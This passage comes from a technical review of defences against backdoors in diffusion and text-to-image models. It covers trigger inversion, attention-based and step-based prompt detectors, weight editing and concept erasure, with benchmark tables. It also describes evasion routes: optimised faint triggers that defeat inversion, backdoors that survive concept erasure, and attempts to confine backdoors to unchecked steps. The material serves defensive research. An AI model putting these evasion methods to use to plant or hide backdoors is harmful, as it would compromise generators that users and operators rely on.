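The defender would need the target image to compute $x_t$ exactly. Mo and colleagues work around this in two stages. For the first 3,000 updates, they replace the target with random noise and use only steps close to $T$, where the target contributes almost nothing. This gives a rough trigger. For the next 1,000 updates, they run the model from the rough trigger with a fast ten-step sampler and use the resulting picture as an estimate of the target to refine the trigger. The whole process took 11 to 24 minutes on one GPU, compared with 30 to 54 hours for training such a model from scratch.

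The reconstructed triggers were closer to the real ones than Elijah's were. The distance fell from 32.9 to 20.7 for BadDiffusion, from 22.6 to 4.3 for TrojDiff and from 43.0 to 30.0 for VillanDiffusion. The distances for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion are still large.

TERD then examines the trigger rather than the generated pictures. It compares noise containing the trigger with ordinary noise, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a trigger that only shifts the noise, the divergence at pixel $i$ is $r_i^2/2$. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the mean of these values, and a small patch raises their variance. In a clean model both should be close to zero. The method also works when the attacker's target is a whole class of images, which would defeat Elijah's uniformity score. Mo and colleagues tested TERD on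 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, and it classified all of them correctly. In their tests, Elijah's trained detector caught only 52 per cent of the models with BadDiffusion backdoors. For TrojDiff, it flagged every model, including all the clean ones.

TERD can also check individual inputs, rejecting any sample of starting noise that is more probable with the trigger than without it. If the reconstruction is exact, the share of wrong decisions is $\Phi(-\lVert r\rVert/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a patch of 14 by 14 pixels that shifts each of its 588 colour values by 1, $\lVert r\rVert$ is about 24, so errors practically never occur. With the same patch at a tenth of its strength, about 11 per cent of decisions would be wrong.

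Mo and colleagues tested whether attackers could evade detection by weakening the trigger in this way. Very faint TrojDiff triggers were harder to detect, but the model's ordinary pictures also got worse. This is probably because the network, like the filter, has trouble telling triggered noise from clean noise, and it can't respond differently to inputs it can't tell apart.

TERD detects backdoors but doesn't remove them. Its input check protects a service that accepts starting noise from outside, not someone who downloads the weights. A defender could use the trigger TERD reconstructs in Elijah's removal losses, though Mo and colleagues don't test this combination.

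### Using more than one step

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, tackle the other limitation of Elijah, its reliance on step $T$. Their method, PureDiffusion, uses the formula for $\lambda_t$ to apply the same kind of loss at many steps:

$$L_{MDS} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t(r,\epsilon),t) - \lambda_t r\rVert^2$$

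The first loss is limited to the first 50 steps of generation because the computer has to trace the trigger's effect through every step up to $t$. A second loss then refines the trigger by comparing the remainders from two noise samples, as TERD's does.

The formula for $\lambda_t$ depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know. As an alternative, Truong and Le plant their own backdoor, with a known trigger, in a copy of the suspicious model and measure $\lambda_t$ there. The values hardly change from one trigger to another. Truong and Le offer this method for defenders without access to the weights, but a defender needs the weights to make the copy. The defender also still has to guess which attack to simulate.

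The multi-step loss alone gave triggers that produced the target 93 per cent of the time but were at a distance of 29.8 from the real trigger. The comparison loss alone gave closer triggers, at 19.3, but they worked only 73 per cent of the time. How closely an inverted trigger resembles the attacker's is therefore a poor measure of whether it works. Using one loss after the other gave triggers that worked 93 per cent of the time, at a distance of 18.3.

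Truong and Le compared the three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The default triggers, such as a grey box, came from the original attacks. The difficult triggers included warning signs and a larger stop sign.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah: accuracy | TERD: accuracy | PureDiffusion: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 75% | 97% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 33% | 41% | 95% |
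| TrojDiff | Default | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 28% | 91% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 28% | 33% | 83% |

A third of the models were clean, so a detector that called every model clean would score 33 per cent. Elijah did no better than that in several of these tests, and neither did TERD against difficult VillanDiffusion triggers. The researchers chose the difficult triggers themselves and had their own method to promote, but the drop from TERD's perfect score is too large to ignore. The results depend heavily on which triggers the testers choose.

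PureDiffusion also combines the two kinds of test, flagging a model if either the generated pictures or the trigger looks abnormal. When one model had three different targets, the picture test was 66 per cent accurate and the trigger test 98 per cent. For triggers that resemble ordinary noise, the picture test was 97 per cent accurate and the trigger test 47 per cent. The combined test was 98 per cent accurate in both cases. Like TERD, PureDiffusion detects backdoors but does not remove them.

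### Cutting out the channels that respond

*Diff-Cleanse* reconstructs the trigger by searching for any pattern that makes the generated pictures alike, without assuming a particular shift in the noise. It generates a batch of pictures with a candidate trigger, converts them to vectors with CLIP and adjusts the trigger to increase the vectors' average similarity.

Some patterns also make clean models produce the same picture every time, which complicates this search. These pictures are usually a flat colour or meaningless noise. An attacker's target is more likely to be a recognisable picture, so the method adds a penalty if the pictures' entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are, is extremely low or extremely high. Without the penalty, detection accuracy for VillanDiffusion fell from 97 to 51 per cent. The penalty assumes that the attacker's target isn't a plain image such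 as a black rectangle, although it could be.

Once the method has a trigger, it flags the model if at least half of the pictures are near-duplicates by its measure. It doesn't need other models for comparison. In tests on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, accuracy was between 97 and 100 per cent for every attack. The inverted triggers also worked much better than Elijah's on some models. For VillanDiffusion backdoors in CIFAR-10 models with fast samplers, they produced the target 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for Elijah's.

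The repair removes parts of the network, which is known as pruning. A channel is one of the parallel feature maps in a layer, and the defender wants to find the channels that the backdoor needs and ordinary pictures don't. Removing each channel in turn and measuring the damage would take too long, so the method estimates the damage from the gradient. Setting a weight $\theta_{ik}$ to zero changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly the weight times its gradient, and the importance of channel $i$ is the sum over its weights:

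$$\mathcal{I}_i = \sum_k \left|\,\theta_{ik}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_{ik}}\right|$$

The defender computes each channel's importance on noisy images with and without the inverted trigger, then prunes the channels whose importance rises most when the trigger is present. Pruning 1 to 2 per cent of the channels in each layer was enough to remove the backdoors. An existing method that ignores the trigger and prunes the channels least important for ordinary images generally had to prune 7 to 13 per cent.

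Removing whole channels appears to be important. When the researchers only set the suspicious weights to zero and left the channels in place, the backdoor tended to return during later finetuning. In one such model, the target image began to appear without the trigger.

After pruning, the defender finetunes the model with the ordinary training loss and a second loss that penalizes differences from the unpruned model's predictions on clean inputs. The main experiments used only self-generated images, 6,000 for the smaller models and 3,000 for the 256-by-256-pixel faces, so the results apply to a defender with no real images.

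The success rate fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the attack. The drops were identical for both pruning methods, so the smaller drops probably reflect backdoors that worked less reliably to begin with. FID rose by about 3 to 4 points. If these models started near 9, as the CIFAR-10 models in the VillanDiffusion sampler tests did, that is an increase of a third or more, compared with an average of 3 per cent for Elijah.

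Pruning has the advantage of tolerating a poor reconstruction of the trigger. Even inverted triggers that rarely produced the target identified the right channels, and pruning them reduced the real trigger's success rate to nearly zero. This would make sense if different triggers for the same target act through the same channels. Elijah's losses instead correct the model's response to one pattern, and the second trigger that An and colleagues found shows how narrow that correction can be.

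On a single GPU, the inversion took 2 to 8 minutes for CIFAR-10 models, the pruning about one minute and the finetuning about 40 minutes. Training the models had taken 18 to 51 hours.

### Attackers who know about the inversion

All these methods depend on traces that attackers didn't try to hide. An and colleagues therefore tested attackers who know how Elijah works. One attacker added Elijah's removal loss to the attack's training so that the model would show no shift at step $T$. The other trained step $T$ normally and introduced the shift only from the following step. Neither attack produced a working backdoor. The first trained the model towards contradictory goals, and in the second, step $T$ never passed on the shift that the next step needed.

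The tests for *Diff-Cleanse* had a similar outcome. When an attacker trained the network to react the same way to clean and triggered noise, the training either ruined the model or left a backdoor that the method still found and removed.

These results show that the shift in the network's response is hard to hide when the trigger is a conspicuous pattern, but they provide little evidence about attackers who change the trigger. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026), by the two researchers who developed PureDiffusion, presents an attack with an optimised trigger that is almost indistinguishable from ordinary noise. They tested this attack, along with VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion, an earlier attack with an imperceptible trigger, against Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion.

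| Defence | VillanDiffusion: backdoored models caught | UIBDiffusion: backdoored models caught | TooBad: backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| TERD | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The results also give PureDiffusion an overall accuracy of 0 per cent on UIBDiffusion and TooBad. That figure can't include the clean models it classified correctly in the VillanDiffusion test, so the share of backdoored models caught is more meaningful, though PureDiffusion caught none of them. The reconstructed triggers were at a distance of about 40 from the real ones, further than in any VillanDiffusion test, which suggests that the inversion itself failed, not just the classification that followed.

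TooBad also undermines the reassurance from TERD's test with weakened triggers. Mo and colleagues scaled down an arbitrary pattern and found that a trigger faint enough to escape detection spoiled the model's ordinary pictures. TooBad's triggers are optimised to be faint, and its backdoored models had better FID scores than those from the two older attacks. TERD's result evidently doesn't extend to optimised triggers.

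*BadRSSD* (2026) reports a similar failure with a different attack, whose trigger is a subtle change spread over the whole input. Elijah detected between 5 and 18 per cent of these backdoors and TERD 7 per cent, and the attack still succeeded almost as often as before. However, the paper wrongly describes Elijah's repair method as pruning neurons, so the removal figures may not reflect the real procedure.

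The TooBad comparison covers detection only and leaves out *Diff-Cleanse*. Elijah's removal losses probably wouldn't help with a reconstructed trigger so far from the real one. Pruning can work with a weak trigger, but the inversion would still have to find a pattern that activates the backdoor at least some of the time. For now, a defender can take a positive result from these methods seriously but can't conclude from a negative one that a model is clean.

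### Why the method does not carry over to text

Trigger inversion works on noise because a defender knows exactly what clean noise looks like. Its average is zero, and any consistent response to a shift from zero is suspicious. Prompts have no such neutral state, because a text-to-image model should respond to words. A search for a prompt that makes the model's pictures alike would find "a plain red circle" long before it found the attacker's trigger.

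The search is also harder. A defender can change a pixel value slightly and follow the gradient, but can't change a word slightly. Stable Diffusion's text encoder has 49,408 tokens, which allow about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, and the defender would have to try each phrase in several prompts. The defender could follow the gradient again by searching among the encoder's vectors instead of its tokens, but the resulting vector may not correspond to anything a user could type.

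The developers of these methods mostly set text triggers aside. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists Elijah and TERD as defences mainly against the three noise-trigger attacks. Mo and colleagues say that defenders can easily deal with text triggers by purifying the text encoder or having people inspect the results. Purifying the encoder would not remove BadT2I or EvilEdit backdoors, which are in the denoising network. Human inspection works only if somebody sees a triggered picture. The defender of a text-to-image model then has a prompt containing the trigger, which the noise methods never use and which reduces the search from billions of phrases to a few dozen words.

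## Finding the trigger in the prompt and editing it out

When a text trigger produces a strange picture, the trigger is in the prompt. A defender who has the prompt and the weights can identify the responsible words, then edit the weights to remove their effect. Neither step needs an image from outside the model. The method suits a meaningless trigger, such as an odd character, because it should have no effect anyway. It suits a trigger like "beautiful dog" much less well, because the repair should restore the phrase's ordinary meaning.

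Since somebody has to notice the suspicious prompt first, most of the research starts with detection.

### Attention maps that look alike

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) detects a triggered prompt from the model's cross-attention maps, then finds the trigger and cancels it. Each word's map normally has its own shape, but when a trigger is present, the other words' maps take on the shape of the trigger's map. The researchers call this the "Assimilation Phenomenon" and suggest that a trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its target.

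Their simpler detector measures how much the maps differ from one another. Let $M^{(i)}$ be the map of the $i$-th of $L$ tokens, averaged over the 50 steps of generation, and let $\bar M$ be the average of all the maps. The score is

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)} - \bar M\rVert$$

If all the maps were identical, $F$ would be zero. The detector flags any prompt with $F$ below 2.5. A second detector measures how the maps vary together (their covariance) and passes the result to a classifier trained on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 ordinary prompts.

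The researchers tested both detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with triggers that were not in the training set. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags).

| Detector | Rickrolling: F1 | VillanDiffusion: F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on $F$ | 95.0% | 78.0% | 86.5% |
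| Covariance classifier | 90.8% | 86.9% | 88.9% |

The threshold did poorly on VillanDiffusion because of false alarms. Recall was 95.8 per cent, but precision was only 66.1 per cent. If each test contained equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, as the full test set did, the detector flagged about half of the ordinary prompts for VillanDiffusion and about 8 per cent for Rickrolling. The VillanDiffusion models were finetuned on pictures of faces, which may have made their attention maps more alike even without a trigger.

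### Halving the prompt

To find the trigger, T2IShield splits a flagged prompt in the middle and generates a picture from the first half. If this picture closely resembles the original one, the search continues in that half. Otherwise it tries the second half. If neither half gives a similar picture, the method treats the prompt as a false alarm.

Suppose the sixth word of an eight-word prompt is the trigger. The search generates a picture from each half of the prompt, and only the last four words produce the target. It then tests words five and six together, which produce the target, and each of them separately, which shows that word six is the trigger. This takes five extra pictures. T2IShield used CLIP to compare pictures, counted a similarity above 0.85 as a match and reached an F1 of 86.4 per cent on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary prompts. The search took about 39 seconds per prompt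 on a consumer graphics card that needed 14 seconds to make one picture.

The search depends on the target filling the picture. With a patch backdoor, half the prompt produces a different scene with the same patch in the corner, and the two pictures may not be similar enough to count as a match. The search can also split a trigger phrase. If "beautiful" ends up in one half and "cat" in the other, neither half activates the backdoor and the search reports a false alarm.

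### Blanking one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues present NaviT2I in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025). The method replaces one token at a time with a blank filler token and measures how much the activity inside the denoising network changes, rather than comparing pictures. It skips very common words such as "the" and runs only the first denoising step.

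Two results support using the first step. In an idealised model, the prompt's influence on the noise prediction provably shrinks exponentially as the noise decreases. And in tests that switched between a triggered and an ordinary prompt partway through generation, the final picture matched whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

Blanking an important word such as "castle" also changes the network's activity a good deal. NaviT2I therefore divides the change in activity by the change in the text encoder's output:

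$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c, c^k)}{\lVert T(c) - T(c^k)\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $c^k$ is the prompt with word $k$ blanked, $T$ is the text encoder, and $\delta$ is the average change in activity in each layer, summed over the layers. A word with an unusually large $V_k$ affects the picture more than its meaning explains. The prompt's score is the largest $V_k$ divided by the average of the values outside the top quarter. For example, if six words had values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, the top quarter would be 1.2 and 4.0, the average of the rest would be 1.0, and the score would be 4. If the last value were 1.3, the score would be 1.3.

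Zhai, Li and colleagues tested eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 1,000 prompts each, half of them triggered. They report accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both.

| Backdoor | T2IShield (covariance): AUROC | NaviT2I: AUROC | NaviT2I: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
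| Rickrolling, whole picture | 94.1% | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| Rickrolling, style | 80.2% | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 62.1% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 70.7% | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| EvilEdit | 57.8% | 85.5% | 71.7% |
| Average of all eight | 78.0% | 96.3% | 89.3% |

T2IShield works well when the backdoor replaces the whole picture, as in its own tests, but much less well when the backdoor changes only a patch or an object. When the change is partial, the other words in the prompt still shape most of the picture, so nothing makes their attention maps look alike.

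NaviT2I's accuracy is often well below its AUROC because the researchers set the threshold only 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of ordinary prompts. If those scores follow a normal curve, about 11.5 per cent of ordinary prompts exceed it. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but it would miss more of the EvilEdit prompts, whose scores overlap with ordinary ones.

The method needs about 7 denoising steps for a typical caption, compared with 50 for a full picture, and took 1.2 seconds per prompt. It should also work on trigger phrases, since blanking any one word usually disables the whole trigger.

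*Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues) checks whether the cross-attention output for each object word still matches the word's meaning. This seems well suited to detecting object swaps, where the word "dog" may have the internal representation of another animal.

### A model of normal denoising

The detectors so far look for a particular sign of a backdoor. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* instead presents a detector, NDDL, that learns what generation looks like without a trigger. At every step it summarises the cross-attention maps, the latent and the noise prediction in a short list of numbers, $r_t$. A small network, trained only on ordinary prompts, predicts the next list from the current one. The error is

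$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

where $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $d$ is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short windows of five steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score, $S$. Averaging over the whole run would hide a backdoor that disturbs only a few steps.

To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning, such as "a", "of" and "with", and computes how far the score typically falls:

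$$C_i = S(p) - \text{median}_v\, S(p^{(i\to v)})$$

Here $p^{(i\to v)}$ is the prompt with word $i$ replaced by $v$. A large drop marks the word as part of the trigger. The median limits the effect of a single replacement that happens to disturb the picture. Before the search, NDDL discards replacement words that change the scores of ordinary prompts too much.

In tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, detection accuracy was between 96.8 and 99 per cent for five attacks. With only one of the three kinds of measurement, accuracy on BadT2I fell from 99 per cent to between 59 and 64 per cent, so the combination matters. The same paper compares how often three methods identify every word of the trigger:

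| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

The sentence trigger, "I like this photo.", is probably the hardest because it is mostly common words. Replacing "this" with "that" may not disturb the trigger much. Under the paper's measure, a method also gets full credit for finding all the trigger words even if it flags harmless ones, and editing those would damage normal use.

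NDDL's search is slow. It tries nine replacements for each word, so a 15-word prompt takes 135 runs of the model, or about half an hour at 14 seconds per run. That is acceptable for one suspicious prompt but not for every prompt a service receives. NDDL finds triggers but has no repair method of its own.

### Three tests of the same detectors

The detection figures depend heavily on who ran the test. The clearest example is EvilEdit, because three papers report the same two detectors' accuracy against it. The third, by Wang, Gu and colleagues, used the detectors as baselines for its own method.

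| Test by | T2IShield: accuracy | NaviT2I: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai, Li and colleagues | 49–51% | 71.7% |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 49–51% | 63.4% |
| *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* | 85.3% | 94.8% |

T2IShield is no better than guessing in the first two tests and fairly good in the third. The third test used a slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion and real users' prompts from DiffusionDB, while the other two used short captions from MS-COCO. Either difference could have affected the results, but nobody has tested them separately. NDDL's lead over the other methods therefore comes from a test in which every detector did unusually well.

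Wang, Gu and colleagues also found that NaviT2I almost entirely missed a backdoor planted with DreamBooth, with an accuracy of 52.7 per cent. The backdoor affected the noise prediction mainly in the middle and later steps, after those that NaviT2I checks. Zhai, Li and colleagues had reported 95.6 per cent accuracy on another personalisation backdoor, so NaviT2I's accuracy can differ widely between two versions of the same attack.

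### Filtering and rewriting prompts

A service can refuse a suspicious prompt immediately, and Zhai, Li and colleagues describe NaviT2I as a firewall for this purpose. But false alarms would make the service refuse ordinary prompts too. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them contain a trigger, a detector that flags 11.5 per cent of ordinary prompts produces about 115,000 false alarms a day.

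Rewriting the prompt does less harm after a false alarm. An early version of this defence changes individual characters and words. For instance, replacing a Cyrillic "o" with the Latin letter disables a Rickrolling trigger and leaves the prompt's meaning intact. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the method has a strong effect but doesn't reveal which prompts had a trigger.

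Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *PEPPER* and rewrite the whole caption. The new caption is far from the old one in wording and meaning but should still describe a similar-looking picture, and it adds some unobtrusive details. They found the method most effective against attacks on the text encoder, and a service can combine it with other defences. However, users lose some control, and they may have chosen the original words carefully.

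Like deleting a known trigger, filtering and rewriting change only the prompt, so they protect the service but leave the backdoor in the weights. The service is exposed again if a software update bypasses the filter or an attacker finds a wording that gets through. Rewriting every prompt can also delay a proper repair, because if the trigger never works, there are no strange pictures for anyone to investigate. A service that rewrites prompts should therefore keep the flagged originals, because the defender needs them to find the trigger and remove its effect from the weights.

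### Changing the cross-attention weights

The quickest way to cancel a known trigger is to calculate new weights directly instead of training the model. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) does this for the cross-attention matrices that turn each token's vector into a key and a value. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues designed it to remove artists' styles and unwanted objects, but T2IShield uses it to make a trigger behave like an empty prompt.

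Let $W$ be one of these matrices, $c_\rho$ the trigger's vector, $c_\varnothing$ the vector for an empty prompt, and $c_j$ the vectors of words whose effect should stay the same. For one trigger, the new matrix $W'$ minimises

$$\lVert W'c_\rho - Wc_\varnothing\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the trigger's keys and values equal to those of an empty prompt. The second keeps the other words where they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. If $C = \sum_j c_jc_j^T$ is invertible, then

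$$W' = W + \frac{(Wc_\varnothing - Wc_\rho)\,c_\rho^TC^{-1}}{1+q}, \qquad q = c_\rho^TC^{-1}c_\rho$$

The trigger moves a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the distance to the empty prompt. Any other word, with vector $x$, moves in the same direction by a fraction $c_\rho^TC^{-1}x/(1+q)$ of that distance. If $C$ is 0.1 times the identity matrix and all vectors have length 1, then $q = 10$ and the trigger moves 91 per cent of the distance, while an unrelated word at right angles to it doesn't move. A word whose overlap with the trigger is 0.3 moves by 27 per cent of the same distance, which could visibly change its pictures. Adding similar words to the preserved list protects them but also reduces how far the trigger moves.

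EvilEdit plants its backdoor with the same kind of calculation as the repair, but with the attacker's target in place of the empty prompt. The repair takes about 5 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### Changing the text encoder

ReFACT, by Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, changes a single layer of the text encoder so that the encoder represents one prompt as it represents another. It first searches for an output of that layer that would have this effect, then alters the layer's weights so that the first prompt produces that output. For a backdoor, the first prompt is the trigger and the second is again empty. In the T2IShield tests, the edit was in layer 7, the search stopped once the match reached a probability of 0.99, and the repair took about a minute.

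T2IShield tested both edits on 16 triggers, with 100 prompts for each. ReFACT reduced the average attack success rate from 97 to 1 per cent, and UCE reduced it to 20 per cent. UCE completely stopped all eight Rickrolling triggers but had no effect on three VillanDiffusion triggers, "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko".

The average CLIP similarity between the picture generated with the trigger and the picture for the same prompt without it was 0.52 before the repair, 0.53 after UCE and 0.85 after ReFACT. UCE had mostly removed the target without restoring the right picture.

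The researchers suggest that meaningless tokens are harder to edit precisely in cross-attention than in the encoder. This may explain the poor pictures, but not why "coffee" and "kitty", which are ordinary words, kept working as triggers. They may have kept working because the encoder leaves traces of the trigger in the vectors of neighbouring words. UCE edits the response to the trigger's own vector and may leave those traces active, whereas ReFACT acts inside the encoder, before it has finished mixing information between words.

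With Rickrolling, the defender would do better to repair the encoder, as in self-distillation, than to edit cross-attention. The attack gives the trigger the same vectors as another prompt, so an edit in cross-attention can also cancel that prompt. Repairing the encoder may still not be enough, because removing the trigger would not remove the distortions of untriggered prompts described in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*.

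VillanDiffusion has the reverse mismatch, since it doesn't change the text encoder and puts its backdoor in a LoRA module attached to the denoising network. Editing or finetuning the encoder stops the trigger from reaching the backdoor but doesn't remove the backdoor.

### Erasing the target instead of the trigger

Someone who sees a model produce unwanted pictures may try to erase the pictured concept from the model, especially if they don't know that a trigger is the cause. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) show why this can fail. They linked a trigger to a concept that a defender would probably want to remove, such as a celebrity's face, and then applied six erasure methods to the concept's name.

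With the most persistent version of the backdoor, after erasure with UCE, a classifier recognised the celebrity in about 2 per cent of the pictures when the prompt gave the name, but in 82 per cent when it contained the trigger. In a similar test with objects, the trigger still worked 72 per cent of the time on average across the six methods, some of which search for other routes to the erased concept. Receler, the most resistant method, reduced the trigger's success with celebrities to 19 per cent but also made the model noticeably worse at drawing celebrities it was supposed to keep. The link between trigger and target also survived erasure in FLUX.1, a newer generator with a different architecture.

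The formula for UCE suggests an explanation. Erasing a name changes the network's response to the name's vector and to vectors that overlap with it. If the trigger is a random string whose vector overlaps little with the name's, the response to the trigger hardly changes, and the network can still draw the face.

Backdoors in the text encoder behaved differently, which fits this explanation. The poisoned encoder gives the trigger nearly the same vector as the celebrity's name, so erasing the name in the denoising network usually removed the trigger's effect too. After erasure, the trigger's success rate in the celebrity test was mostly below 10 per cent. The main exception was AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that edits the text encoder itself, after which the trigger still worked 44 per cent of the time.

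The defender in these experiments erased only the target, so the results don't show that a defender who knows the trigger would fail to remove it. But testing a model with the target's name gives no evidence that the trigger has stopped working. Braun and colleagues found that T2IShield could still separate triggered from ordinary prompts in the models with the most persistent backdoor, with an AUROC of about 90 per cent, so a defender may be able to find the trigger and edit that instead.

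### When the trigger should mean something

Cancelling the trigger is the wrong repair when the trigger is a phrase that people use. Wang, Gu and colleagues give the example of an EvilEdit backdoor that makes "beautiful dog" produce a zebra by replacing the phrase's keys and values with those for "zebra". If the defender maps the phrase to an empty prompt, "a beautiful dog on a beach" no longer produces a zebra, but the edited phrase doesn't encode a dog either. The model will probably draw an empty beach or some other animal.

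In tests, UCE nearly eliminated EvilEdit's target but seriously damaged the images generated from ordinary prompts. Judged by attack success rate alone, this would count as a complete repair. ReFACT handled a one-character trigger well but had much less effect on triggers of several words.

Editing out a single word can cause the same loss. Mapping "coffee" to nothing disables a VillanDiffusion trigger, but it may also leave the model unable to draw a cup of coffee. The similarity measure in the T2IShield tests wouldn't detect this, because it uses a comparison picture generated from a prompt without the trigger word.

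An obvious improvement would be to map the phrase to a non-empty prompt. The UCE formula allows any destination, so the defender could replace $c_\varnothing$ with the vector for "dog" or "lovely dog", if the model still draws those correctly. Wang, Gu and colleagues used an empty prompt, so their result is little evidence of how well this would work. The defender would also have to identify the trigger exactly and decide what it should mean. That is easy for "beautiful dog", but much harder for a long prompt in which the search has flagged several plausible words and the only clear evidence is that the picture is wrong.

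## Taking the reference from another model

When a defender has a suspicious prompt but can't tell which words form the trigger, another image generator can supply the missing clean images. Suppose "a beautiful dog on a beach" produces a zebra. The defender gives the same prompt to a second model, called the reference model, which draws a dog, and finetunes the backdoored model on that picture. Because the prompt contains the trigger, the finetuning corrects the model's response to it without anyone having to find it. The reference model can have backdoors of its own, as long as it draws this prompt and others like it properly.

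Wang, Gu and colleagues built TNC-Defense on this principle. Its detector, TNC-Detect, flags suspicious prompts and identifies the generation steps at which they disturb the model. Its repair method, TNC-Detox, then retrains the model at those steps on images from the reference model.

### A jump between neighbouring steps

With an ordinary prompt, a diffusion model's noise prediction changes little from one step to the next. The detector measures this change for a prompt $c$ as

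$$\text{TNC}_t(c) = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

where $\hat\epsilon_t(c)$ is the noise prediction at step $t$ and MSE is the mean squared error. TNC stands for "temporal noise consistency", although a high value means that the predictions are inconsistent. Wang, Gu and colleagues recorded these values for 500 ordinary and 500 triggered prompts in each of several backdoored models. With a trigger in the prompt, the value jumped at certain steps, probably because the backdoor has to pull the picture off its normal course at some point.

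A single threshold for all steps works badly, because the predictions fluctuate much more at the start of generation than later. The detector therefore uses 500 ordinary prompts to calculate the average $\mu_t$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step, and sets the threshold at

$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t, \qquad k_t = 2.5 + 3.5\cdot\frac{\sigma_{max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{max}-\sigma_{min}}$$

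The multiplier $k_t$ is 2.5 where the predictions fluctuate most and 6 where they fluctuate least. Suppose the most variable step has an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the most stable step has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.002. The thresholds are then 0.10 and 0.022, so a value of 0.04 is normal at the most variable step and suspicious at the most stable one.

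The detector checks roughly the first 30 of 50 steps and flags the prompt if any value exceeds its threshold, so an ordinary prompt has about 30 chances to cause a false alarm. If the values were normally distributed and the steps independent, a multiplier of 2.5 at every step would flag about 17 per cent of ordinary prompts. The higher multiplier at the stable steps lowers this rate.

Across five backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, TNC-Detect averaged 86.1 per cent accuracy, and NaviT2I, the detector that blanks one word at a time, averaged 75.1 per cent. Zhai, Li and colleagues, who developed NaviT2I, had measured its accuracy at 89.3 per cent in their own test of eight backdoors, so the size of TNC-Detect's lead depends on the choice of test.

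The test with EvilEdit, the backdoor that turns a "beautiful dog" into a zebra, is particularly hard to interpret. Zhai, Li and colleagues kept only the triggered prompts that activated their version of the backdoor. In the repair experiments by Wang, Gu and colleagues, only 46.8 per cent of the triggered EvilEdit prompts produced the target. If a similar proportion failed in the detection test, a detector that caught every prompt with a visible effect and raised no false alarms would score only about 73 per cent. TNC-Detect scored 74.4 per cent. TNC-Detect may also have reacted partly to the subject of the picture, because all of the triggered prompts in this test mentioned a dog and none of the ordinary ones did.

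### Attempts to evade the detector

Wang, Gu and colleagues also tested three ways to evade TNC-Detect. In the first, the attacker trains the backdoor with a penalty on differences between neighbouring noise predictions. A stronger penalty made the backdoor harder to detect, but it also spoiled the model's pictures, with or without the trigger. The network needs to change its prediction as the picture develops, and the penalty discourages all such changes.

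The second test varies classifier-free guidance, a setting that lets users control how strongly the picture follows the prompt. This setting directly changes the size of the noise predictions. A detector calibrated at the common value of 7.5 became much less accurate at other values, while the backdoor still worked every time. A service can solve this by calibrating the detector separately for each value it offers.

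In the third test, the attacker tries to confine the backdoor to the late steps, which the detector doesn't check. Two patch backdoors confined this way never produced their targets, because only fine detail can still change in the late steps. The same backdoors always worked when confined to the early steps, and the detector was 93 to 94 per cent accurate. However, a patch is a conspicuous target, and an attacker who only wanted to add a faint texture might succeed using the late steps alone.

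### Turning one prompt into a hundred pairs of pictures

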